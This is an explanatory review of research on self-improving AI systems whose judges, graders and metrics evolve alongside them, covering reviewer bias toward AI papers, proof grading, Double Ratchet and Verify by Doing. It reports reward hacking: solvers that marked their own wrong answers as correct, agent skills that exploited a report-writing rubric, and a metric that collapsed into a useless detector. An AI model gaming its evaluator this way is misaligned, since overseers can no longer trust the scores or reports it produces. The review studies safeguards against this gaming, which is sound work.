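AI reviewers are known to be lenient towards AI-written papers, and the fixed-judge system's reviewer accepted them at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. A reviewer's score became

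p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

Here p₊ is the reviewer's accuracy on human papers that the conference accepted, p₋ is its accuracy on human papers that the conference rejected, and r is the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. Accepting everything and rejecting everything both score 0.5, so a reviewer has to tell papers apart to do better.

The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI papers at similar rates. According to the July post, it roughly kept its accuracy on the human papers. In the revised paper, its accuracy on 100 held-out papers was 80%, compared with 84% for an earlier reviewer from the same run and 88% for the fixed-judge system's reviewer. The 4-point drop from the earlier reviewer could be luck. Nobody knows how many of the AI papers deserved acceptance, which is a larger problem because similar rates would be right only if the AI papers were about as good as the human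 ones.

The results on Olympiad proofs are mixed. Three AI graders marked each system's proofs of 20 problems out of 7.

| Prover | Average mark | Share with at least 6 marks | Share with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built prover | 4.07 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Fixed-judge prover | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Evolved prover with the best overall balance | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Evolved prover with the best proof score | 4.33 | 61.7% | 48.3% |

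The best evolved prover has the highest average, but the hand-built one produced more perfect proofs, as both the July post and the revised paper report. The standard errors are about 0.4 marks, so the evolved prover's lead could be due to chance. The lead also depends on the system's own grader, which evolved alongside this prover. With the other two graders, the evolved prover scores 4.03 and the hand-built one 4.08. Only the revised paper includes this comparison.

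The evolved grader did better than the prover. In a separate experiment with a weaker model, it matched human marks exactly on 67.3% of 548 proofs. But a version that could rewrite its grader's code while keeping the same judge throughout the search matched them on 65.7%, so replacing the judge added little there.

### Moving the tasks instead

A designer can also keep the judge and make the tasks harder. In another experiment, Iacob and colleagues had agents write reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The selection tasks began with ordinary walking. After 20 evaluations the researchers added obstacles, and after 50 they added wider ones. They report that this improved results on jumping, which the search never used, compared with selecting only on walking. The researchers had written the schedule in advance, so the system could not influence what would count as success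 later.

Automating such a schedule makes the scores harder to interpret. *MetaBench-Harness* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a benchmark to keep it difficult. In one round, the system found that 121 of the 180 model-task combinations it examined had failed because of the answer's format, such as extra text around a correct answer. It then stopped raising the difficulty of the affected tasks. Without that check, the lower scores would have looked like evidence that the problems were harder.

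In some games, the test gets harder as the opponents improve. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. The opponents can keep improving, and the rules of the game still determine who wins. Few other tasks have rules that decide the result in this way. Beating the latest opponents also doesn't prove overall progress, because program C may beat B and B may beat A while A still beats C.

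### A metric built from ten examples

The anchors in the Red Queen Gödel Machine contain around a hundred examples each. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, use far fewer. Their method, Double Ratchet, improves an agent's skills and the metric that scores them at the same time. The metric is a combination of small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of flaw, so a person can read it. The system creates, revises and retires these detectors according to three sources of evidence:

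- They should agree with ten reference items whose quality is known.
- They should fit the consensus over a larger set of unlabelled outputs.
- A second, held-out set of reference items checks the metric, which never reads them.

Ten examples would be very little evidence without the other two sources. A detector that guesses at random on a yes-or-no label has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. In a search over 1,000 such detectors, the chance that at least one matches all ten is about 62%.

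Zhang and colleagues compared Double Ratchet with the same skill-improvement process run on the best metric available for each task, either ground truth or a written rubric. Double Ratchet achieved 88% to 110% of that process's held-out improvement on programming, database queries and report writing. For example, if the process gained 10 points with ground truth, 88% would mean it gained 8.8 with the evolved metric. A figure above 100% may be noise, or may mean that a rubric was a poor guide.

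When the researchers removed the safeguards based on the reference items, the metric collapsed into a detector that found nothing useful, much like the self-marking solvers that gave themselves full marks for wrong answers. Removing the process for revising and retiring detectors didn't cause a collapse.

The held-out items weren't enough by themselves, though, and the safeguard that worked came from outside the metric. In the report-writing task, the agent's skills began to exploit the rubric, and a separate AI judge detected it. Adding one detector fixed the problem, and another judge then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the comparisons where it had a preference.

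### The ceiling moves to the reference examples

Both systems still depend on fixed ground truth, so they can't entirely escape the limits of a fixed benchmark. Iacob and colleagues prove a version of this. If an anchor has N equally weighted examples and the system measures accuracy on it exactly, each new reviewer must get at least one more example right than the reviewer it replaces, so there can be at most N replacements. The anchor can become saturated just as a benchmark can, because a reviewer that gets every example right can never be replaced.

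The anchor can also pass on its biases, as conference decisions can in DGM-Hyperagents, and it may not resemble what the system later produces. The early DeepSWE reviewers were selected for their performance on known patches, but then accepted nearly every new one. The authors think the way to overcome these limits is to add other objectives, such as the penalty for accepting AI papers, and keep the anchor as a guardrail. Those objectives need their own justification, because the anchor can't show whether they are right.

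A changing judge can still be useful. Labelling a hundred papers takes much less work than building a benchmark that can grade any new paper, and an anchored judge can give useful guidance where a fixed test gives none. But a rising score from a changing judge is poor evidence of progress. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine's charts, the best agent's score falls each time a stricter judge replaces the previous one, even though the agent hasn't become worse. The researchers measured progress by testing the finished agents on held-out tasks or with a common panel of judges. Designers can change the test that guides self-improvement as often as they like, provided they use the same test to compare the first and last versions of the system.

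### How small can the fixed part be?

In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to improve a system without labelled examples. While working on a single task, the system rewrites the instructions for two agents, an Actor that does the task and an Evaluator that checks the result with tools. For example, after the Actor fills in a budget spreadsheet, the Evaluator reads individual cells to check the totals, instead of only confirming that the right headings are there. A new Evaluator replaces the current one if a fixed AI reviewer finds the new one's reports on the same outputs better supported, regardless of which Evaluator's reports it reads first.

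The table shows the share of tasks completed on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, and τ³ Banking, which tests customer service under a bank's rules.

| Method | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial Evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine without benchmark scores | 31.8% | 41.2% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine without its labelled anchor | 33.7% | 41.2% |
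| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine with benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Verify by Doing achieved about 70% of the gain achieved with benchmark scores. On AutomationBench, more than half of its improvement over a single attempt came from making six attempts and letting the initial Evaluator choose one. The active checks and the evolving Evaluator each added a little. The score fell to 34.3% without the active checks, and was 35.4% with the checks but a fixed Evaluator.

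These results don't show that a self-modifying system can safely run without ground truth. The system starts over on each task and stops after three rounds, so its mistakes have little time to build up. The task's requirements, the reviewer and the rules for accepting changes stay fixed, and the spreadsheet provides evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent says. Lin and colleagues also needed the official answers to tell whether the method worked.

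*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* uses a frozen judge model with as few as 0.6 billion parameters. A second model learns to write detailed marking criteria that help this judge rank pairs of answers correctly. The system builds those pairs from its own output, without human labels. The fixed judge isn't ground truth, because if the system ranks a pair wrongly, the criteria will lead the judge to rank it wrongly too.

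The number of trusted examples a project needs depends on what they are used for. A few can expose a judge that has collapsed. For example, a judge that accepts everything will get five of ten examples wrong if half are bad. Choosing between two competent judges takes far more. If one judge is 80% accurate and the other 85%, testing each on 100 examples gives a standard error of about 5 points on the difference, which is as large as the difference itself. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 900 examples per judge, or fewer if both judge the same examples and tend to make the same mistakes. Examples used to choose a judge become part of the selection process, so the final comparison needs a separate set.
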